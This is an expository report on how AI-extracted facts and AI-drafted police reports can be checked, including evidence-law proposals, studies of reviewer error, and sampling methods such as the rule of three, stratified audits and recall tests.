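A defendant who obtains the log may still want to keep the software's output out of the trial. Under US federal law, an expert who relies on AI must show that the method is reliable, but the law is less clear when an ordinary witness presents the output. In the abstract of a forthcoming article, posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin says that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator.

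Proposed Rule 707 was meant to close this gap. It would apply to AI output that a party offers without an expert, if the same conclusion from a human witness would count as expert testimony. The party would have to show that the output rests on sufficient facts or data and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Many public commenters said the original term "machine-generated" was too broad, and the federal committee on evidence rules wrote a new draft limited to AI. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes the new draft's two main additions. The party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain the system, and would have to give the other side reasonable notice.

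The committee did not recommend adopting the rule, and in June its parent committee sent it back for further study, according to the law firm Proskauer. LexVisio (2026) listed a meeting with technical experts for 15 October. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since reported that officials were moving towards shelving the project.

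Even if it took effect, the rule would probably apply to few extracted facts. Reporting that S4 contains the word "laptop" takes no expertise, but inferring forced entry from a splintered frame might. If it does, a party offering that inference would have to show that the system draws it reliably. The log entry for one fact cannot show this, because reliability depends on how often the system is right across many cases. A prosecutor can avoid having to show this by following the source link to S2 and calling the officer who saw the frame, because the jury then hears the officer's testimony instead of AI output.

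## What human reviewers do with source links

A link from "forced entry" to S2 helps only if somebody follows it and judges whether the sentence supports the fact. The log entry for the stolen laptop shows that a supervisor approved the correction at 14:05, but not whether the supervisor read S5 closely or just pressed a button. In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's court rules on AI, Williams (2026) judges reviewers by how often they accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. A reviewer who approves everything scores 100% on the first measure and zero on the second.

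Two recent experiments on source links measured how much people trusted an answer and how useful they found a passage, but not how many errors they caught. Evidence on missed errors comes mainly from studies of AI-drafted police reports, where officers check the text against a recording or their own memory.

### Citations, trust and checking

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, recruited 303 people online. Each person asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. Some people's citations were web pages that a search engine had found for the answer, while others' were random pages from earlier participants' questions.

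People trusted answers with citations more, and five citations earned no more trust than one. Random citations earned less trust than relevant ones but still more than none. The effect was small, however. The reported test statistic, F(2, 3037) = 10.23, implies that the number of citations explains under 1% of the variation in ratings:

η² = (2 × 10.23) / (2 × 10.23 + 3037) ≈ 0.007

The test also seems to treat about 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave ten, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

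Participants checked the citations of only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or just under 10%. Even that may overstate how often they checked, because hovering over a citation with the mouse was enough to display its web address. They trusted the answers they checked less than the ones they didn't. Some may have lost trust after finding a poor source, but others probably checked because they already had doubts, which is how Ding and colleagues interpret the result. If doubt prompts checks, reviewers are least likely to check plausible errors, such as a stolen laptop that the system wrongly extracts from a burglary report.

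These participants earned two dollars and had nothing at stake. A detective about to make an arrest would surely check more often, but a clerk who had to approve several hundred facts before the end of a shift might not.

### What a passage saves and what it hides

A passage displayed next to the answer takes less effort to check than a web page. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* describes BLIP, a system that finds such passages by removing sentences from the document for as long as the model still gives an equivalent answer. It then shows the user what remains. In the 2026 study, eight people judged answers about four documents with BLIP's passage, with passages from a search for similar text, or with no passage. They rated each passage's usefulness from 1 to 5 and said whether it contained the right amount of information.

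| Document | Usefulness: BLIP | Usefulness: search | Right amount: BLIP | Right amount: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police report | 4.1 | 3.1 | 75% | 38% |
| Legal document | 5.0 | 3.1 | 100% | 25% |
| Scientific paper | 4.9 | 3.3 | 88% | 20% |
| Financial document | 5.0 | 2.8 | 63% | 0% |

BLIP's passages were least useful for the police report. One consisted of a heading about the use of force and the reporting officer's name, so it was unclear whether that officer had used force. People who had no passage, or an inadequate one, typically ran about two keyword searches and skimmed 18 matches to find the relevant text.

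A good link saves that work, but searching can expose errors. A reviewer who searches the burglary report for "laptop" finds the word in both S4 and S5, while one who follows a link goes straight to S4, where the highlighted sentence seems to settle the matter. BLIP's method would hide S5 completely if the model overlooked the phone call there and answered that the laptop was stolen, because deleting S5 wouldn't change that answer. The remaining passage would correctly show what the model's answer depends on, but it wouldn't help the reviewer check whether the answer is true.

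Whether links help overall depends on the share of facts that people check and the share of errors they notice when they do. In the burglary report, a careful reader of the linked sentences alone could question two of the three misleading facts, while a reader of the whole report could question all three. If that pattern held generally, people with links would have to check more than one and a half times as many facts as people without them to catch more errors. This seems achievable, since one sentence takes much less time to read than five. But the checks in Ding and colleagues' experiment also took almost no effort, and people skipped nine in ten of them.

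### Time saved and time spent checking

AI-drafted reports pose a similar problem for the reviewer, who must compare a short, fluent text with a longer and messier record. Vendors sell the software mainly on speed. In RTI International's podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), the criminologist Ian Adams recalls Axon's claim that Draft One would cut report-writing time by 82%. *No man's hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial of the software with 85 patrol officers, found no gain in speed. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, also found no time saving in their trial, according to EFF.

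Adams says on the podcast that about half the officers in the randomised trial nevertheless believed the software had saved them time. This casts doubt on studies that rely on officers' own estimates. In *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), officers using a different system estimated that it saved 21.93 minutes per report, or 41.81% of their usual writing time, and rated its drafts 4.46 out of 5. *From Weapons to Events* (2026) criticises this way of evaluating police AI because neither officers' acceptance of a tool nor the time it saves shows whether its output is true to the evidence.

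Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement*, studied ADA, a program used in Hertfordshire, England, to draft witness statements from video calls with victims of domestic abuse. ADA produced a first draft in two or three minutes, but the whole process took longer than the old method. For criminal investigations, administrative work rose by 48 minutes and the call by 6. Across all incidents, the researchers expected an extra 18.5 minutes per incident, or 43 to 67 minutes per shift.

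The Hertfordshire figures come from routine performance data, not a randomised trial, and cover only the first version of ADA, which its developers were still correcting. The researchers suggest that longer calls may reflect more careful questioning. Officers' opinions varied with their experience and writing ability. One officer with dyslexia reported saving a huge amount of time, while others found it faster to write the statement themselves.

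Axon's Form One is closer to fact extraction because it fills in the fields of a report. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* quotes emails from police in an Indiana town, who complained that it got names and number plates wrong even when they were stated clearly in the footage. One officer wrote that a form that used to take 30 seconds now took three minutes. The emails are complaints rather than measurements, but they show that these officers were finding at least some errors. An officer who has just dealt with a car can easily spot a wrong number plate, but an overstated account of how a door came to be open is harder to notice.

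Careful checking can use up the time that automatic drafting saves, so a police force that bought the software to save time has a reason to keep the checks short.

### Errors that reviewers catch and miss

The best argument for officer review is that the officer was there and is best placed to add what they saw but did not mention, which body-camera audio misses. Officers can also catch serious errors by comparing a draft with the recording. Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports*, describe an Australian test of Draft One on a past case. The draft included a claim that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, but an officer who reviewed the footage found that she had said there were no threats.

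In Hertfordshire, both the officer and the witness read the statement before the witness signed it. Officers who had used ADA were confident that these two readings would prevent misrepresentation, but Walley and Glasspoole-Bird were less sure. ADA's error log included an invented description of clear weather and an unobstructed view, and a claim that a man had a "known history of violence". Such details are common in witness statements, so they don't look out of place. In another case, the officer's version had a man knocking a phone out of the victim's hand during an emergency call, while in ADA's version he took the phone and disconnected the call. A reader under time pressure could easily accept either version.

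An exercise at Carnegie Mellon University tested officers more directly. *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo by the project's organiser, reports that experienced officers tried to correct prepared reports containing invented details, omissions and events in the wrong order. They missed many of the errors, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife when encountered. The officers had no training in editing AI-generated text, and no real case depended on the result, so officers in a police department might do better.

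Professional writers also miss errors in AI drafts. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) describes journalists who edited AI-written scripts for short news videos. Four of the six major errors they left in came from the AI, although these included empty dialogue and excessive length as well as missing facts. One journalist, asked about a script that had somebody "training" their own railings, replied, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing."

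A false draft can also change the memory that an officer would use to check it. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later, the participants read an AI-generated report that was either accurate or contained false information. The false information impaired their memory of the incident and influenced how they perceived it, especially if they identified strongly with the police. An officer who attended an incident should remember it better than participants who only read a summary, but if a draft has already altered the officer's memory, rereading the draft will seem to confirm it.

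### Supervisors' approval and officers' signatures

Supervisors provide another check, since they often have to approve a report before it goes further. In a follow-up to the Draft One trial, Adams et al. asked 92 supervisors, who had approved reports for almost 22 years on average, to rate 80 of its reports without knowing which involved AI. Twenty of the reports were AI-assisted, according to the ACLU, a US civil liberties organisation that opposes such software.

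The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy. The estimated difference would move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. They approved only about 22% of reports, and the rate was the same with and without AI, so the lower accuracy ratings did not lead to more rejections.

The accuracy ratings measure how accurate the reports seemed, not how many errors they contained. Accuracy was also one of six qualities rated, and its p-value was 0.038. If AI made no difference and the six ratings were independent, at least one result that strong would occur by chance about one time in five.

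A signature, such as the one California requires, makes one person responsible and gives that person a reason to read carefully, but it is weak evidence that the reader caught the errors. Williams cites *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a lawyer filed documents containing hallucinations even though the law firm's written policy required independent verification of AI output. The policy did not specify how much checking the tool and task required.

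Errors that an officer misses when reviewing a report can cause problems in court. The Federation of American Scientists' memo quotes a warning from prosecutors in King County, Washington, about an otherwise excellent AI-assisted report that mentioned an officer who was not at the scene. An officer who swears that such a report is accurate will be proved wrong, and defence lawyers could raise the mistake for years. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief who appears on the RTI podcast, expects people to check new software carefully at first and then become complacent. His worst case is an officer who testifies, "I don't know, the AI wrote that, I signed it."

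Most cases involve no such cross-examination. Ferguson (2025) points out in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that the police report is often the only official account of an incident, and that minor cases receive little further investigation. An error the officer misses during review may then influence the charge and the plea bargain without anyone looking at the recording.

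### Review screens that make people look further

The simplest improvement is to show more than the linked sentence. In Hübers and colleagues' system for company documents, lawyers see the highlighted passage on its original page and can leave an item pending if they are unsure. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) describes a screen that splits each sentence of a summary into separate claims and shows how the evidence for a claim is spread across several documents. For the burglary, a screen could mark every later mention of the laptop along with S4. The reviewer would then see S5 even if V's phone call were in a supplementary report, provided the program linked the mentions in both documents to the same laptop.

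Another design hides the extracted value until the reviewer has answered the question. The reviewer reads the narrative, enters what was stolen and only then sees "laptop". The memory experiment gives an indirect reason to try this. The false report misled participants even though they had read an accurate account the day before, so it is safer for reviewers to write down their answer than to rely on memory. Adams similarly suggests that, when drafting, officers begin with their own notes or dictation, let the software put them in order, and then edit every sentence. Answering first takes longer, so it is probably practical only for facts that could do serious harm, such as who is a suspect or who had a weapon.

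Spearing and colleagues tested two safeguards. Some participants actively looked for errors in the AI report, and some watched body-camera footage of the incident. Both safeguards were largely effective, according to the article's abstract, but the team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), describes the protection as partial. A review screen could therefore show the question "What is wrong with this fact?" instead of only an approval button, and open the recording at the relevant moment.

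Planted errors can measure whether reviewers are paying attention. Axon already has a product that inserts errors into drafts, but according to the Federation of American Scientists' memo, this may not work well because the errors differ from those AI is likely to make. Changing "appeared splintered" to "was splintered" would test whether the officer compared the draft with the source, whereas an absurd sentence tests only whether the officer read the draft.

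Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%, and also correct 30 real ones. If real errors are equally hard to spot, there were about 30 / 0.6 = 50 of them, so about 20 remain. But 20 planted errors are too few for a firm estimate. The true detection rate could plausibly be from 39% to 78%, which would leave about 8 to 47 real errors. The system must also remove every planted error that reviewers miss, or the test will add false facts to the database.

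Requiring reviewers to give a reason for approval would help only if the question were specific. A reviewer could justify approving the stolen laptop with "V reported it stolen", which is true and sensible, without reading S5. Asking for the last sentence that mentions the laptop would lead the reviewer to S5, and the answer would also go into the validation log for an auditor to check.

Critical facts may justify a second reader. If two people each miss 40% of errors independently, only 16% will get past both. But two people who see the same highlighted S4 will probably make the same mistake, so the second reading will add almost nothing. The second reader should receive the whole narrative, without the link or the first reader's answer, and write down what was stolen and who was a suspect. Someone with time to read the file would then review any differences between the two answers.

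## Auditing large numbers of facts

A second reader can work through the whole narrative to check a few serious facts, but no police force can do this for its entire database. The Rochester program found 6,686 events in 450 reports, about 15 per report. If comparing one event with its source sentence takes 30 seconds, checking them all takes 56 hours. A force that writes 50,000 reports a year would have about 743,000 events to check, which would take about 6,200 hours, or a year of full-time work for nearly four people.

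The 30 seconds is an assumption, but Butcher, Zilka and colleagues (2023), in *Optimising Human-Machine Collaboration for Efficient High-Precision Information Extraction from Text Documents*, timed similar work on judges' sentencing remarks in British murder cases. Their tool, ELICIT, suggests answers to up to 18 questions about a case, such as whether the victim was vulnerable, and shows the passage behind each suggestion. In its faster setting, a review took an average of 102 seconds, or roughly six seconds per question, regardless of the document's length. The reviewer was one of the researchers, so ordinary staff would probably need longer. Five of 260 answers were wrong because the reviewer saw too little of the text. In one case, the judge had found that the amount of planning counted neither against the murderer nor in the murderer's favour, but the passage contained only half of that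 finding.

### Checking only the doubtful facts

Reviewing only the facts with low confidence scores saves time but can miss errors with high scores. In Rochester, 3,069 events scored below 0.80, and checking only those would take 26 hours instead of 56. The other 3,617 would enter the database unchecked. "The suspect did not kick the door", for example, is wrongly labeled as a forced entry with a score above 0.80.

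Butcher and colleagues measured the effect of having a person review only the least confident answers and letting the software decide the rest. Saving 40% of the reviewer's time this way lowered precision (the share of recorded answers that were right) by about 20% and recall (the share of true answers that the system recorded) by about 10%. The researchers point out that the method works well only if the confidence scores match the real error rates. A police force that uses it therefore also needs to review a random sample of the high-scoring answers.

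### How many checks are enough

Suppose an auditor checks *n* randomly chosen facts and finds no errors. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of that result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *n* = 300 and *p* = 1%, it is 0.049, so an error rate of 1% or more would produce a clean sample less than one time in 20. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, a guide to testing software that sorts documents for lawsuits, give the shortcut, known as the rule of three:

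*n* ≈ 3 / *p*

Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 checks with no errors. The rule applies only if the sample contains no errors. With one error in 300, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

Estimating an error rate takes more checks than showing that it is low. To estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *d* at 95% confidence, the auditor needs

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

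For a rate of about 5% and a margin of one percentage point, this gives 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0001, or about 1,825 checks, which take about 15 hours at 30 seconds each. The number is nearly the same for 743,000 events as for seven million, which is why sampling suits large databases. For a collection as small as Rochester's, a standard correction reduces the number of checks to about 1,430.

The formula assumes that the auditor draws each fact separately. Checking all 15 events in one report is quicker, but a bad scan or an officer's confusing writing can cause errors in several of them at once, so the later checks add less information. Statisticians therefore multiply the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of facts per report and *r* measures how alike they are. With 15 facts per report and a modest *r* of 0.1, the factor is 2.4, and the auditor needs 4,380 events from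 292 reports.

### Sampling rare and serious facts

A simple random sample contains few of the facts that can do the most harm. If 2,000 of the 743,000 events name a suspect or a weapon, a sample of 1,825 will include about five of them. *Stratified sampling* solves this by dividing the facts into groups and drawing a separate sample from each. The force might check 300 of the 2,000 serious facts and 1,000 of the rest. It could even check all 2,000, which would take 17 hours.

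The auditor then needs to weight the results. Suppose the auditor finds 24 errors among the 300 serious facts (8%) and 20 among the 1,000 others (2%). Pooling the two samples gives 44 errors in 1,300 checks, or 3.4%. This is far too high for the whole database, because serious facts make up nearly a quarter of the sample but under 0.3% of the database. Weighting each rate by the size of its group in the database gives 2.0%. The force should publish the 8% as well, since the overall figure doesn't show it.

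*Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) used this method in research on race-blind charging, in which prosecutors decide on charges after software has removed details that could reveal a person's race. A language model had assessed 4,879 documents, and a person checked 103 of them. Each short document had a 3.84% chance of selection and each long one had a 0.715% chance, so each checked short document represented about 26 documents and each checked long one about 140. Most of the documents were long, but only 25 of those checked were, so a single error among those 25 could shift the result noticeably.

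Ahmadia and colleagues consider simple random sampling sufficient for most lawsuits and recommend stratification only where particular groups matter. Such groups matter in a crime database, because an overall error rate counts a wrongly named suspect the same as a wrong jacket colour, although the wrong name is more serious.

### A 2% error rate and 13,000 cases

An error rate per fact also understates how many people the errors affect. If 2% of facts are wrong and errors are independent, the chance that a case with 15 facts contains at least one error is

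1 − 0.98¹⁵ = 0.26

In 50,000 reports, that is about 13,000 cases. Errors that cluster in the same reports would affect fewer cases, though each would contain more of them. At the extreme, every fact would be wrong in 2% of the reports. If errors are independent, keeping the share of affected cases below 1% would require an error rate under 0.07% per fact. By the rule of three, showing this would require checking about 4,500 facts and finding no errors.

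An average error rate of 2% is low enough for an analyst counting burglaries, because a few wrong entries barely change the total. It doesn't help the man in the grey jacket, whom the database lists as a suspect, because he alone is harmed if his entry is wrong. His entry is also far more likely to be wrong than the average one, because the form has no slot for bystanders. He needs somebody to read S3 and correct the record, and the force needs to measure the error rate for suspects separately.

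### Testing for what is missing

None of these checks can reveal an omission such as S5, because they all start from extracted facts. Lawyers have long dealt with a similar problem in electronic disclosure. In American civil lawsuits, each side must hand over the documents the other side has validly requested, called *responsive* documents. Software often helps find them among millions of others.

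The usual test is to reread a random sample of the discarded documents. The share that turns out to be responsive is called *elusion*. *A Request for “Three-Strata Validation” Was Denied* (Berman, 2026) describes a 19 August ruling by a federal court in Washington, D.C. Both sides had agreed to this test, but the plaintiffs also wanted the defendants to recheck the documents already marked responsive. The court denied the request because rechecking those documents cannot identify what is missing.

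A review can have low elusion and still miss many responsive documents. In an example from Ahmadia and colleagues, a collection of one million documents contains 100,000 responsive ones. The review discards 900,000 documents, 5% of which are responsive, so it misses 45,000 responsive documents and its recall is only 55%.

Sampling only the discarded documents can also give a wrong estimate of recall. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from ACEDS, an association of disclosure specialists, gives a hypothetical example in which software ranks five million documents and people read only the top million.

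| Group | Documents | Responsive in the sample | Estimated responsive documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and marked responsive | 250,000 | 450 of 500 | 225,000 |
| Read and marked non-responsive | 750,000 | 200 of 500 | 300,000 |
| Never read | 4,000,000 | 40 of 2,000 | 80,000 |

An auditor who samples only the unread documents assumes that the readers made no mistakes, and calculates recall as 250,000 / 330,000, or 76%. Sampling all three groups gives 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%. Rechecking the documents marked responsive finds no new responsive documents, but without it the auditor doesn't know how many of the 250,000 belong in the numerator.

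The gap can also be large in practice. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* discusses a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave on 45,004 documents from an archive about opioid marketing. A team of 24 people reviewed them with software that learned from the team's decisions. The standard test of the discarded documents gave a recall of 100%. An expert then read 1,000 documents drawn from the whole collection, without knowing how the team had marked them, and this test gave a recall of 64%. The expert found only 73 responsive documents, so the margin of error is about 11 points either way, far too little to explain the gap. A reviewer had read the missing documents and wrongly rejected them.

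### Rereading narratives blind

A well-known court order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018) sets out a test that avoids this error. The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois required samples of 500, 500 and 2,000 documents from the same three groups as in the table. The parties had to mix all 3,000 and give them to a lawyer who knew the case but not how anyone had marked the documents. According to ACEDS, courts in lawsuits over Uber and insulin prices later required the same samples after a defendant proposed to test only the discarded documents. In *In re Peanut Farmers Antitrust Litigation* (2020), a federal court in Virginia instead set a target of three percentage points for the margin of error on recall, but capped the sample of documents marked non-responsive at 2,500.

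For extracted facts, the equivalent of a discarded document is roughly a sentence that no extracted fact links to. In the burglary report, those sentences are S1 and S5, so an auditor who sampled unlinked sentences could find V's phone call. But S2 has a link, so the auditor would not notice that the system omitted the word "appeared" from it. Sampling whole narratives is therefore better. Readers who have not seen the system's output list every fact the database should contain, and the auditor compares their lists with the extracted facts. If they list 3,000 facts in 200 reports and the system extracted 2,400 of them, its recall is 80%.

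Readers also miss facts, and comparing two readers' lists gives an estimate of how many they both missed. Suppose one reader lists 90 facts, another lists 80, and 72 appear on both lists. The second reader found 72 of the first reader's 90 facts, or 80%. If the second reader also found 80% of all the facts, there are 80 / 0.8 = 100 in total. Together the two readers listed 98, so they both missed about two. The estimate is too low if both readers tend to overlook the same things, such as a retraction on the last page.

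Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a second round in which the reader sees the software's answer and may change their own, with every change logged. Three of them work for Relativity, which makes document-review software. In the Redgrave study, the expert saw the AI's reasons on 151 close calls and changed ten from non-responsive to responsive. If those changes were right, the expert had missed 10 of 83 responsive documents, or 12%. Cameron objects that no second expert judged whether the first had corrected mistakes or had merely been persuaded by the AI. An auditor should therefore keep both answers and calculate recall with each.

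Recall also counts trivial and important omissions equally. The Broiler Chicken order describes recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but requires the parties to consider how new and important the missed documents are. A system that misses ten jacket colours may be good enough for a crime analyst, but missing S5 may lead a detective to look for a thief who doesn't exist.

### Gavel and the facts left over

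Reading whole narratives is slow, so it would help if software could point to text that the system has not used. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) introduces a method of this kind for testing AI summaries of American civil rights lawsuits. A language model checks the AI's summary of each case, and one already written by a legal expert, for 26 items such as the filing date, the parties and the terms of any settlement. For each item, it records every value with the text that supports it.

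The program then removes all the text that these values and their supporting passages cover. A language model lists the separate facts in the remaining text, which the researchers call *residual facts*. They found such facts in 78% of the experts' summaries, with an average of 6.8. One example is that a case is closed. The checklist has no item for this, so a test based on the checklist alone would never detect its absence.

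Dou and colleagues tested twelve models on 100 cases. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a precision of 66.6% and a recall of 55.3% on the checklist, and ten of the twelve had precision at least ten points above recall. The researchers conclude that the models omit information more often than they invent it. Precision here measures agreement with the expert's summary, so a true detail the expert left out counts as an error. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

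Scores were lowest for settlements. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.97 out of 1 on the filing date but 0.12, 0.11 and 0 on the three settlement items. Only eight of the cases had settlement terms, so the settlement scores are rough. A plausible reason for the low scores is that settlements usually appear near the end of the documents, while the parties' names occur throughout. Withdrawals of complaints are also rare and come late.

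Models also read the documents in short pieces and updated the checklist after each one. This raised recall by 28.2 points on average, and by 36.6 points for settlements. But wrong values also stayed on the list from one piece to the next, and the overall score was lower than when a model read everything at once. A police force could use the piece-by-piece method to find possible omissions, as long as a person checked them before they entered the database.

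For the burglary report, the residual method would set aside S2, S3 and S4, which have links, and list the facts in S1 and S5, including "The laptop was at V's office". It would not recover "appeared" from S2, because it treats a linked sentence as fully used. It also depends on a language model to list the leftover facts. Dou and colleagues compared five models with human annotators on this step, and the models' F1 scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.70, so the list itself has gaps.

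Knap and colleagues improve their form after each batch of Slovak verdicts by having a language model propose new items for details that the existing ones do not cover. One proposed item was attempted bribery, which occurred in only one of 200 drink-driving descriptions. The researchers warn against deleting items just because they are rare. If the police form gained an item for "person seen nearby, no known connection", the man in the alley would no longer have to be recorded as a suspect.

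A reviewer who only confirms the software's suggestions is unlikely to find facts it missed. With one suggestion per search method, ELICIT's users found 56% of the correct answers in the sentencing remarks. With up to three, they found 78%, but the review took 227 seconds per document instead of 102.

### Correcting a total with a checked sample

A random sample can also correct statistics calculated from all the extracted facts. Suppose a system records forced entry in 6,000 of 10,000 burglary reports, or 60%. Readers check 400 randomly chosen reports in full.

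| | Reader: forced entry | Reader: no forced entry |
|---|---|---|
| System: forced entry | 180 | 60 |
| System: no forced entry | 20 | 140 |

The system wrongly added forced entry in 60 reports and missed it in 20, so its figure is too high by (60 − 20) / 400, or ten percentage points. The corrected share is 50%. This method is called *prediction-powered inference*, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula:

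corrected share = *p* − average of (system's answer − reader's answer)

Here *p* is the system's share over all the reports, and each answer is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The variance of the result, which determines the margin of error, is

*p*(1 − *p*) / *n* + (*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)²) / *m*

where *n* is the number of reports the system processed, *m* is the number the readers checked, *a* is the share with a false yes (0.15) and *b* the share with a false no (0.05). The first term is 0.24 / 10,000 and the second is 0.19 / 400. Together they give a margin of about 4.4 points, so the true share is probably between 46% and 54%. An analyst who treated the system's answers as true would report 60% with a margin of one point, and would be precisely wrong.

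Using the software makes the estimate only modestly more precise. The readers' 400 answers alone would also give 50%, with a margin of 4.9 points. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the number of checks needed falls by roughly *R*² × 100%, where *R*² is the squared correlation between the predictions and the truth. In the table, *R*² is 0.375, so a version of the method that adjusts the predictions' weight could match the precision of 400 unaided checks with about 250.

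If the predictions are poor, the simple formula can give a wider margin than the readers' answers alone. This would happen if the system were wrong in 30% of the reports, with as many false yeses as false noes. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) warns that even the adjusted version often brings little improvement, and that predictions are rarely equally good for all kinds of cases. A police force might therefore correct each district separately, but each district would then need its own sample.

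Errors also distort comparisons. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites earlier research in which treating predictions as observations led to biased estimates of how one variable depends on another. If the system over-records forced entry mainly in reports by one verbose officer, that officer's district will seem to have more violent burglars. Methods exist to correct such analyses too, including the one the race-blind charging study used with its unequal sampling probabilities.

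The correction fixes the total but not the individual records. About 1,500 of the 6,000 reports with a recorded forced entry are probably wrong, but the police force knows which ones only for the 60 in the sample. The correction also relies on the readers being right. If they accept a splintered frame as proof of forced entry, the corrected total will include their mistake.

### Who may read the sources

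Auditors must be allowed to read the narratives, and few people are. Rochester keeps its reports in a secure computing environment and does not publish them, so outside researchers cannot repeat the study. Butcher and colleagues did all the reviewing themselves or with collaborators, partly because descriptions of murder and child abuse can traumatise readers.

Outsiders may not get the audit results. New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026) reports that a court refused to make LinkedIn disclose elusion estimates and error rates for its AI document review. Under the standard the court quoted, the other side must first identify a specific deficiency, which is hard to do without those figures. Criminal cases have different disclosure rules, but a defendant who asks for a police force's error rates may face the same argument.

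Reference annotations are scarce because they take a long time to make. *Ontology for Policing* had none. Dou and colleagues spent 160 hours on theirs, and a forensic psychologist in an earlier study cited by Butcher and colleagues spent more than 600 hours annotating 24 online conversations. An agency could start with 200 blind-read reports and add some each month. It should keep these reports from the developers, because a system tuned on them will score better on them than on new reports.

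### When the model changes

An audit result applies to only one version of the system. A new model, prompt or set of categories may correct old errors and introduce others, so the force can't assume that the error rate is unchanged. The lists that readers made during blind reading describe the narratives, so they remain valid when the software changes, but people have to revise them if the categories change. Before replacing the old version, the force can run the new one on the same reports and compare the results.

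Comparing the old and new output for the whole database shows which facts to check next. If an update changes 3% of 743,000 facts, checking all of the roughly 22,300 changes would take 186 hours. A sample of the changes would show whether the new version is right more often. The auditor also needs a sample of the unchanged facts, since both versions may share an error. A human approval should carry over only if the document, the fact and the source passage are all unchanged.

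ELICIT also alerts the user when an update finds something new in a report that a person has already approved. In V's case, such an alert could bring up S5 months after a reviewer accepted the theft. Without it, the error would probably remain, because people are unlikely to reread a record marked as checked.

### Matching people and spreading corrections

Errors become harder to contain when a database connects people across reports. The Rochester program found a median of four participants per report. Four people in each of 50,000 reports would produce 200,000 mentions and about 20 billion possible pairs. If the software compared every pair and wrongly matched only one in a million, it would make 20,000 false matches. Real systems compare only likely pairs, such as people with similar names, but those pairs are also the easiest to confuse.

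A false match between people in two reports can give one person the other's history even if every fact in both reports is correct. Checking facts against their source sentences will not expose this error, so the auditor has to sample the matches separately and read both reports. To find missed matches, the auditor needs a different sample, drawn from unmatched pairs with similar names or dates of birth.

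When someone finds an error, the correction has to reach every copy. By the time the records officer withdraws the record that V's laptop was stolen, it may also be in an analyst's spreadsheet, a monthly total, a prosecutor's file and another force's database. Directive 2016/680 requires police who have passed on incorrect personal data to notify the recipients without delay. To do that, the force must know who received the data, and each copy must keep the fact's original number so that the recipient can find the entry. If a spreadsheet entry contains only the words "laptop, stolen", the recipient can't match it to the correction.

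The force can also test whether corrections reach every system that received the original facts, for example by looking up 300 recently corrected facts in each one. If all 300 are correct in a given system, the rule of three puts the share of corrections that failed to reach it below about 1%. The test covers only the systems that the force knows about, so it would miss a printout in a detective's desk that still lists the laptop as stolen.
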